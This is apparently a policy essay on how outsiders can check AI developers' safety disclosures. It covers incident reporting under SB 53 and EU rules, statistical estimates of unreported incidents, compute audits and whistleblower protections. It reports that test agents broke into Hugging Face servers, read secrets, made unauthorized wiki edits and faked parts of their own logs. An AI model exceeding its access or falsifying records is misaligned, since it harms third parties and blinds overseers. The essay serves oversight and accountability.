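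Comparing the complete list of test records with the complete computing log would catch even one deleted test record, and ordinary software can do this if both use the same identification numbers. But someone who can delete a test record may also be able to delete the matching log entry, so the check is much stronger if a separate organization, such as a cloud provider, keeps the log.

The auditor would also need to know that the company had run the agreed program on the agreed files. Sealed hardware might eventually provide that assurance, but it would not protect the program from text in the records written to mislead it. A company that words its public filings to suit the software that reads them could do the same with internal memos.

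The answers can also leave out important information, as the automated summaries did in Anthropic's experiment with planted saboteurs. An auditor should therefore ask for the most worrying passages too, with sensitive details blacked out where necessary. Brundage and colleagues also describe letting a few members of an audit team read restricted material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Those members could check some of the program's answers against the original records.

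Employees may also write less down once they know an auditor's program will read what they write. If they move a disagreement about a release from a message thread to a phone call, the program will find only the decision, and the auditor will have to ask them about the rest.

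## Incidents and models missing from the published record

Since 2023, outsiders have repeatedly learned of important events that a developer had left out of everything it published. The best-documented cases concern OpenAI, perhaps partly because more people were examining it.

| What was missing | When it happened | When the public learned | Who brought it to light | Did OpenAI know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
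| A hacker's theft of information from OpenAI's internal messaging system | Early 2023 | July 2024, more than a year later | The New York Times | Yes |
| Thousands of edits by OpenAI agents on a German wiki | May to July 2026 | September 4, 2026, about four months after they began | Two outside researchers, through Reuters | Apparently, though it is unclear from what date |
| Warning signs before the Hugging Face hack | May and June 2026 | August 2026, two to three months later | OpenAI | Yes, but its staff misjudged them |
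| The hack of Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 16, 2026, and OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face | Not until days after Hugging Face had stopped it |
| Agent activity on at least 12 more websites | Mostly May to July 2026 | September 9, 2026, up to four months later | Independent researchers | Nobody has established this |

The New York Times reported that a hacker breached OpenAI in 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' online discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

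Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it before OpenAI did. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reports that Hugging Face described an attack by an autonomous agent on July 16, without knowing which model was behind it, and that OpenAI acknowledged the agent as its own on July 21. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

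OpenAI had received warnings, however. Sabin (2026) summarizes the technical report that the company published on August 26. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents going online without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff let the test continue. The agents later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, which no outsider could have noticed.

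Reuters reported that Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. They discovered the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorized agent behavior. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI had given these agents ordinary web-search tasks. He argues that the company knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face hack. Part of his evidence is that someone using OpenAI's network addresses visited the site just before the activity stopped.

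*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other researchers then found traces on at least 12 more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Nolan writes only that the agents "seemingly" came from OpenAI, and Byrd told Nolan that some of the activity fell outside the period he had first described. OpenAI said it was reviewing its agents' activity and had so far found nothing matching the Hugging Face incident, according to Geo News' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (2026).

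Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. KQED pointed out that month that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI might have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Within weeks, Sabin notes, Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems in tests before release, so its earlier silence had not meant that it had no incidents.

### Concealed, not reportable or unnoticed

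Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "We had no reportable incidents this year," although one of its models broke into another company's network. There are three ways this could happen:

- **Concealed:** The developer knows about the break-in, knows that it should report it and hides it. The sentence is a lie.
- **Judged not reportable:** The developer knows about the break-in but concludes that the rules do not cover it. If it has read the rules correctly, the sentence is true.
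- **Unnoticed:** The developer has not detected the break-in, or has not realized that its own model was responsible. The sentence may be false, but the developer believes it.

An honest company could leave out a serious incident because the legal definition is narrow or its monitoring is poor. A ban on false statements can deter concealment, but it does not widen the definition or improve the monitoring. SB 53's good-faith exception may even protect a developer that failed to notice an incident.

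The 2023 breach is one of the incidents judged not reportable. OpenAI's executives told staff and had reasons for not telling the public. Those reasons can be criticized, since details of how a company builds its models may matter to people other than its customers, but misjudging what to disclose is different from making a false statement. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until after the victim had stopped it. The earlier alerts are harder to classify, because staff saw them but did not understand how serious they were.

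The omission of the wiki from the August technical report could be either concealment or a judgment about scope. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. But unnamed employees said that they had known about the activity for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but as Fortune describes it, the denial does not address the claim about executives. The report would have omitted the wiki under either account, so readers cannot tell from it which is correct. OpenAI later conceded that it and others needed to be more transparent about unintended AI behavior, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*.

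An outside investigation can have the same gaps as the company's own account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI excluded the wiki from their investigation.

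Reviewers could miss an incident even with full records. Some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). A regulator that plans to have a language model read a company's logs should first test the model on logs that contain known incidents.

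A reviewer who reads only documents can catch an omission when the developer has promised the missing item in another document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports an example from September 14, less than two weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. By contrast, no company had promised a list of the websites its agents visited, so a reader had nothing to compare the August report with.

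### What the rules count as an incident

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or injury, either from tampering with or theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. A third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

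European law covers a broader list of incidents. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers to report such incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each kind of event.

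| Event | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it is catastrophic | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 15 days, but only if someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic | 5 days |
| Death | 15 days, if it results from weight theft, loss of control or a catastrophe | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days for injuries with the same causes; property damage only above $1 billion | 15 days |
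| A model deceives its developer to escape controls | 15 days, under the conditions above | No separate category |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California's law requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only deception in tests designed to elicit it. KQED partly explains the decision by saying that the law excludes evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Since agents had faked parts of their logs, the incident was at least arguably reportable as deception. The law also requires a materially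 higher catastrophic risk, which was probably the greater obstacle.

Under the European code, the hack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. That duty may not have applied, however, because Sabin reports that the intrusion was driven mainly by a research model that OpenAI used only internally and had not put on the European market. The wiki edits would probably fall outside both sets of rules, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

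The California and European deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and the European deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The California State Assembly's analysis described the bill's deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, which would have been stricter. Under the enacted text, the deadline never starts for an incident the developer doesn't discover, so a developer with poor monitoring has less to report.

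The public cannot see the reports that arrive, and legislators seem to know little more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the act.

Stronger reporting requirements have wide support. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI itself wants the state to strengthen the law. Singer and colleagues write that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and Mowshowitz wants companies to be required to disclose all rogue activity by their models. The Office of Emergency Services counters that the act is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office has a point, because agents run millions of tasks and an official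 who received a report of every minor violation might overlook the important one. A reasonable compromise would be a rule that requires a report whenever a model enters a system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

Until then, enforcement depends on incidents that have already become public. The attorneys general of Alabama and California both subpoenaed OpenAI over the hack. California's attorney general is now suing and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

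### Models that only employees use

A developer can use a model for months before publishing anything about it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Sabin reports that an internal model from the same family as Astra was active in a test on July 19, 2026, so OpenAI was using such a model at least 46 days before it released Astra on September 3. Some models are never released to the public.

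During this period a model may be more dangerous than it will be after release. Chan said that models inside the companies may not have had much safety testing and sometimes lack safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies. The eventual system card may describe the model with its safeguards on, and so may not represent how employees had used it. Gioino quotes Chan making this point about published evaluations in general.

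California requires large developers to submit summaries of internal-use risk, but these may arrive only every three months. A company could therefore start using a model internally the day after it files one summary and release the model before the next is due. The requirement also covers only assessments the company has already made, so the company has nothing to summarize for a model it has not yet assessed.

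Companies sometimes reveal an internal model by announcing something the model did. In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refuted a central assumption about how much computing some logic problems require. The paper credited the core algorithm to an internal Claude model working without human input. Readers learned that Anthropic had a model capable of this by mid-October, but not what else the model could do, how many employees used it, or what limits applied to it.

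Bad news can also lead a developer to disclose an internal model. OpenAI's July announcement about Hugging Face mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the public learned of that model because it had helped break into another company. Without a discovery or an accident to explain, a developer has little reason to mention an internal model, and by Dye's reasoning, readers can infer little from its silence.

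### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they cannot count directly. They catch some fish from a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check how many are marked. If two-fifths are, the first batch probably contained about two-fifths of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for two lists of incidents. Suppose a developer lists 20 incidents in a year. Outsiders independently find 10, and 4 of those are also on the developer's list. The developer therefore recorded 4 of the 10 incidents that outsiders happened to find, or 40 percent. If it recorded the same share of all incidents, the total is

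20 / 0.4 = 20 × 10 / 4 = 50.

The two lists together contain 20 + 10 − 4 = 26 different incidents, so about 24 are on neither list.

This estimate is rough because it is based on only four matches. Three matches would have given a total of about 67, and five would have given 40. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate to about 45, with a 95 percent interval from the 26 known incidents to about 69.

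The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that outsiders are equally likely to find an incident whether or not it is on the developer's list. In practice, conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Suppose there were really 100 incidents, 20 conspicuous and 80 obscure. The developer lists 14 of the conspicuous ones and 6 of the obscure ones. Outsiders find 26 percent of the conspicuous incidents and 6 percent of the obscure ones, about 10 in all, and on average 4 of these are on the developer's list. The counts are the same as before, so the formula again gives 50, but 74 incidents are missing from both lists instead of 24.

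The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap will be too small if outsiders avoid incidents on the developer's list. A journalist has little reason to investigate an incident that the company has already disclosed, and Von Arx and Byrd were looking for unauthorized activity that nobody had reported. With two matches instead of four, the formula would give 100.

Outsiders cannot list incidents that leave no trace on the public web, such as an agent reading secrets inside its own developer's network, so the method cannot estimate how common these are. Both lists must also use the same definition of an incident. The wiki and the 12 other sites could count as 13 incidents or as one. OpenAI had disclosed none of them, and with no overlap between the lists, the formula requires division by zero and gives no upper limit.

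California could still try the method on its own data. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential state portal where both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. That gives the office two lists, and it could include an estimate of the missing incidents in the anonymized report it must produce each year from 2027. But both lists will probably be too short to use as long as an incident usually has to injure someone to qualify.

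### Computing records as evidence

Incidents may leave no trace outside the company, but training a large model takes chips, electricity and time. Suppose a modern AI chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would draw 140 megawatts, enough for a large town.

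Other organizations would have records of the computing resources a developer uses. Chip makers know how many chips they delivered, utilities know how much power a site used, and cloud providers know who rented which machines. An auditor could work out how much computing the developer had available, subtract its declared training, experiments and customer service, and ask about the remainder. Outsiders can make a rougher estimate of capacity from satellite images of data centers and their cooling equipment.

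The computation that a large company's accounts leave unexplained can be enough to train a large model. A developer with a million such chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year, so an error of only 1 percent in its accounts would be larger than a complete training run at California's threshold. Power records alone would not help much, because the same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Customer demand varies more during the day than a training run does, but a company can fill the quiet hours with other work.

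Records from the chips would be more precise. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that every snapshot belongs to a training run the developer has declared. If an undeclared run had used 10 percent of the chips, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96 percent of the time. If it had used 1 percent, that chance would fall to 26 percent, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of including one.

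Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out a more complete scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND Corporation report. They describe six largely independent ways for governments to check on one another, so that a government trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

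The 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues needs less new technology because it would have auditors examine how a company allocates its computing power. But the allocation figures come largely from the company, which can also refuse to provide them, as Anthropic did when it dropped METR's planned check of its computing budget. An auditor would want to compare the figures with records from a chip supplier or cloud provider.

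These methods work only for chips inspectors know about. A company could train a model on machines rented through a subsidiary or in another country, and inspectors who sampled its declared data centers would never see those machines. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with undeclared sites.

Computing records are also much better at revealing training than use. Once a model exists, employees can run it on a small fraction of the chips that trained it, and further training that gives it a dangerous skill may take very little computing. Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models that matter. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the act's definitions by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether people outside the developer can verify which models the law covers.

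## What employees reveal and what protects them

Computing records can show that a company trained a model it never declared. They can't show who decided not to disclose it or why, but some employees will know. At a frontier developer, a small team runs each test of dangerous capabilities, a few managers see the results, and someone approves the published text. Any of these people could expose a false statement that would pass every document check and every test of the released model.

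### What only staff may know

Employees may know things that outsiders cannot learn by testing a model. If a team ran a test five times and published only the lowest score, an outsider who reruns the test learns nothing about the four discarded scores, but the engineer who started the runs knows how many there were. Skipped procedures are just as hard to detect from outside. A model behaves the same way whether its developer tested it before or after employees began using it, so an evaluator cannot tell from the weights which came first. Outsiders also cannot test a model they have never heard of, even if hundreds of employees use it every day.

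Employees can also explain what a record means. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the people who drafted OpenAI's framework would know which of the two rules the company had in mind. When a security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's agents in June 2026, the on-call staff let the test continue. A log can record their decision, but only they can explain what they thought the alert meant.

### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

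There are too few cases at AI companies to estimate a detection rate, so the best figures come from research on fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Financial rewards increased the share that employees revealed. In health care, where a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in industries without such rewards.

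The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of its members covered 1,921 fraud cases they had investigated, from 138 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 percent of the cases, and just over half the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about 22 percent of all cases. External audits exposed 3 percent. But the cases in the survey were mostly frauds against the employer, such as theft by a colleague, which employers usually want to hear about. An engineer who reports that a test result is missing from a system card is accusing the employer, so the 17 percent from Dyck and colleagues is the closer comparison.

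Both samples contain only detected frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists tried to estimate how many others go undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, so any fraud at those companies was more likely to come out. The economists compared them with other companies and estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. If employees expose 17 percent of that third, they expose roughly 6 percent of all frauds.

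Even that figure does not measure how likely an employee who knows something is to report it, because nobody can count the people who knew and stayed silent. The chance that anyone reports a result probably depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows about a discarded result has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 20 such people, the chance of at least one report is 64 percent. With three, it is 14 percent. A company that limits sensitive results to a few people for good security reasons therefore also makes a report less likely.

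### Non-disparagement terms and the "right to warn"

Companies can also use contracts to make reports less likely. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after media coverage, though the law had offered him little protection.

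That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that broad confidentiality clauses in their contracts kept them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

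Retaliation is hard to prove even when the timing looks suspicious. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Some former employees have warned the public without revealing hidden facts. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and said AI could become too powerful for people to control. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify at a hearing on October 5, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Such warnings may influence legislators, but opinions about where the technology is heading do not help anyone verify a system card.

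### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating it from outside.

OpenAI told reporters on October 1 that the three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The more specific accusation, that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organization, came from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI has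 not published details. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers.

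The three answered the allegations in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny having given The Information details of a model design that would be harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their own work on agreements between companies to limit such designs. According to the letter:

- Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, but the company was writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way.
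- Balesni discussed his work on those agreements with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

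They add that colleagues were also passing around an allegation about a board-level memo, which the company had never raised with them.

OpenAI repeated its position the next day, saying in a post quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) that a "thorough investigation" had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The main factual disagreement is over whether the policies were clear. Both accounts could be largely accurate if Korbak told METR something that a written policy prohibited but that his colleagues routinely shared. Checking this would require the policies in force that summer, the messages to METR and the findings of the company's investigation. OpenAI has all of these, and the researchers presumably no longer do. Both sides have reasons to present the events favorably.

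Koch stresses that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord on outside evaluation, and after Sam Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for evaluators on September 12. The timing looks bad, but a company could sincerely want evaluators inside and still dismiss someone for ignoring its procedures. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or narrow what outside auditors could see. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the four organizations it later made agreements with. Apollo's complaint in December about the scope of its own assessment is closer to the fear about narrower access.

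Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from reporting. If they lowered each person's chance of reporting from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance of at least one report from a group of 20 would fall from 64 percent to 18 percent. Employees who cannot tell what is allowed will probably avoid even some things that are, so the three researchers ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

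### Whom the laws protect

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing information, or use a contract to prevent the disclosure, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Sayidali and colleagues mention only the catastrophic danger, which makes the law sound narrower than it is. The protection for reporting violations is likely to matter more to someone who knows about a false system card.

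California's general whistleblower law gives some protection to employees outside this group who report a suspected violation of a statute to a government agency or a superior. Neither law clearly protects independent contractors.

In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened a confidential channel where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected those who report such breaches. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. The directive works through the member states' own laws, so an engineer in San Francisco who uses the channel may find it hard to enforce the protection against an American employer.

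**The United States.** Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect employees and independent contractors, including former ones, who report:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system
- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security

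Under the bill, employees could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. The list does not include city councils, so it would not cover testimony like that which Coxon was due to give. Sayidali and colleagues praise the bill for protecting people who report dangers that are not yet illegal. They say it is unclear, for example, whether current law would have protected an employee who warned a government body before the Hugging Face hack. But the bill also requires the employee to reasonably believe that someone failed to respond properly to the danger, which may be hard to argue when a company has only just learned about the problem.

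An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not force the employee into arbitration first.

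The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, as Cooper and Burke (2026) describe in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Congress still had to agree on a final text, so the protections were not yet law.

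Under both SB 53 and the federal bill, once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This would help in a case like the January dismissal, where each side gives a different reason. Neither measure pays a reward, even though the health care figures suggest that rewards work.

### A missing test, worked through

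The hypothetical developer described earlier reported in its system card that a model solved 12 percent of the tasks in a hacking test, below the threshold of 20 percent. Suppose it reran the test with better tools and the model solved 24 percent. A manager removed the second result from the draft, and the company released the model without the extra safeguards. An engineer on the testing team saw both scores.

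She is probably a covered employee under SB 53, because her job is to assess this kind of risk. She has reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke its own framework and published a misleading statement, both of which can violate the act. She does not need to be right, so she would keep her protection even if the second run later turned out to be invalid.

Her position under European rules depends on the developer's confidential Model Report, which she may never have seen. The code of practice requires that report to contain every relevant result, though the public card can omit some. If the 24 percent figure is in the report, the AI Office already knows about it. If she works in a member state and has reasonable grounds to think the figure is missing, the directive would protect her.

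The federal bill fits her case less well. No federal law requires a system card, so she would have to argue that the omission broke some other federal law, such as one against misleading investors, or that the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. A model that crosses the company's own danger threshold is decent evidence of such a danger. If the second score had been 14 percent, she would have little to argue.

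Her protection also depends on whom she tells:

| Recipient | SB 53 | EU directive, if she works in a member state | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Protected if the omission qualifies |
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Not an EU reporting channel | Protected if the omission qualifies |
| The EU AI Office | Not listed | Protected | Unclear, because the bill does not say whether foreign regulators count |
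| METR or a similar evaluator | Not listed | Generally not protected | Not listed |
| A journalist | Not listed | Only in limited cases, such as imminent danger to the public | Not listed |

The row for evaluators shows a serious gap. These laws give the engineer little or no protection if she tells an embedded evaluator what she knows, even though the evaluator works near her, understands the test and may be looking for exactly this kind of discrepancy. A developer's contract with an evaluator could fill the gap by stating that employees may answer the evaluator's questions without prior approval. Anthropic took a step in that direction by encouraging its staff to talk to METR's team. After the OpenAI dismissals, staff elsewhere may want the permission in writing.

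### Reporting inside the company

The engineer would probably start with her own employer. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the person monthly updates on its investigation and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. The European code's examples of a healthy risk culture include an annual reminder of the company's whistleblowing policy and a rule against retaliation. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024.

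Such channels can correct an honest mistake quickly and without exposing secrets. They are weaker when the person responsible for the problem is senior, and anonymity offers little protection if only three people saw the 24 percent. Employees can be safer when they speak about general policy because many can speak together, as 394 OpenAI employees did when they signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, according to Korbak and colleagues.

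### How much weight a report deserves

The engineer could be wrong about what happened. Perhaps the model found the answers online during the second run, and the manager rightly threw out the result after a discussion the engineer did not attend. Staff at a large company see only part of its work, and secrecy rules limit their view further. Reports can also come from people with a grievance.

Suppose that 10 of 100 developers have concealed a failing result. An insider reports 30 percent of the real cases, and someone mistakenly accuses 3 percent of the honest developers. The chance that a reported developer really is concealing something is

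(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.03) = 0.030 / 0.057, or about 53 percent.

So an employee's report raises the probability of concealment from 10 percent to about 50 percent, which is more than enough to justify an inspection but far too little to justify a penalty. If nobody reports a developer, the probability falls only from 10 percent to about 7 percent. The absence of whistleblowers is therefore very weak evidence of a company's honesty, especially if its staff are afraid.

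Fear also affects which problems come to light. People are more likely to speak if they can afford to lose their jobs, have already decided to leave, or already believe that AI is very dangerous. An employee whose visa depends on the job has more to lose. Reports may therefore cover the concerns of safety researchers fairly well but miss problems that only a junior contractor or a data-center technician could see. The fear is reasonable. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their duties significantly changed.

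Companies have good reasons to keep details of weapons tests and training methods secret, and OpenAI is right that it needs to trust people who handle such material. But a confidential report to an official puts secrets at much less risk than a newspaper article. Federal trade secret law already reflects this difference by giving immunity to people who disclose a secret to a government official in confidence solely to report a suspected violation of law.

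### Using a report to direct an inspection

An employee's report is most useful when it narrows down which records an inspector needs to check. A small random sample of a company's 10,000 test runs will almost certainly miss a single deleted record. If the engineer says the second run took place in the first week of March, the inspector can check every run from that week, or about 190 if the runs were spread evenly over a year. A date, a model version and the name of the test therefore help more than a general complaint that the company is careless about safety.

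The inspector has to avoid exposing the source. A request for one log from one afternoon would quickly lead the company to the few people who knew about it. The inspector could instead demand the records of all hacking tests from January to June, which would include that log without identifying anyone, and a language model could do the first reading of the extra material.

The inspector also needs the power to obtain the records, which California's Attorney General and the AI Office have and METR does not. An inspector with that power should go to any outside sources first, because a company that learns of the inquiry could delete or alter its own files. If a cloud provider's log contains a large job from the right week and the company's test records have no matching entry, the inspector has evidence of a missing run without relying on the engineer's word.

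## Evidence from other industries that checked records against reality

Inspectors in other fields have often compared an organization's records with evidence it did not control. Four well-documented cases each involve a weakness that AI developers' documents share.

| Case | Weakness | What reviewers had read | What changed the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories in Gujarat | The company chooses and pays its auditor | Auditors' pollution reports | Unannounced repeat measurements |
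| Volkswagen | The product behaves differently in tests | Laboratory results | Measurements on the road |
| Iraq | The declaration is incomplete | Iraq's declarations and the records of listed sites | Foreign intelligence and visits to unlisted sites |
| Wirecard | Documents confirm only other documents | Company accounts and letters about bank balances | Answers from the banks themselves |

### Auditors whom the factories paid

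Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits a year and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a system with four changes:

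- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
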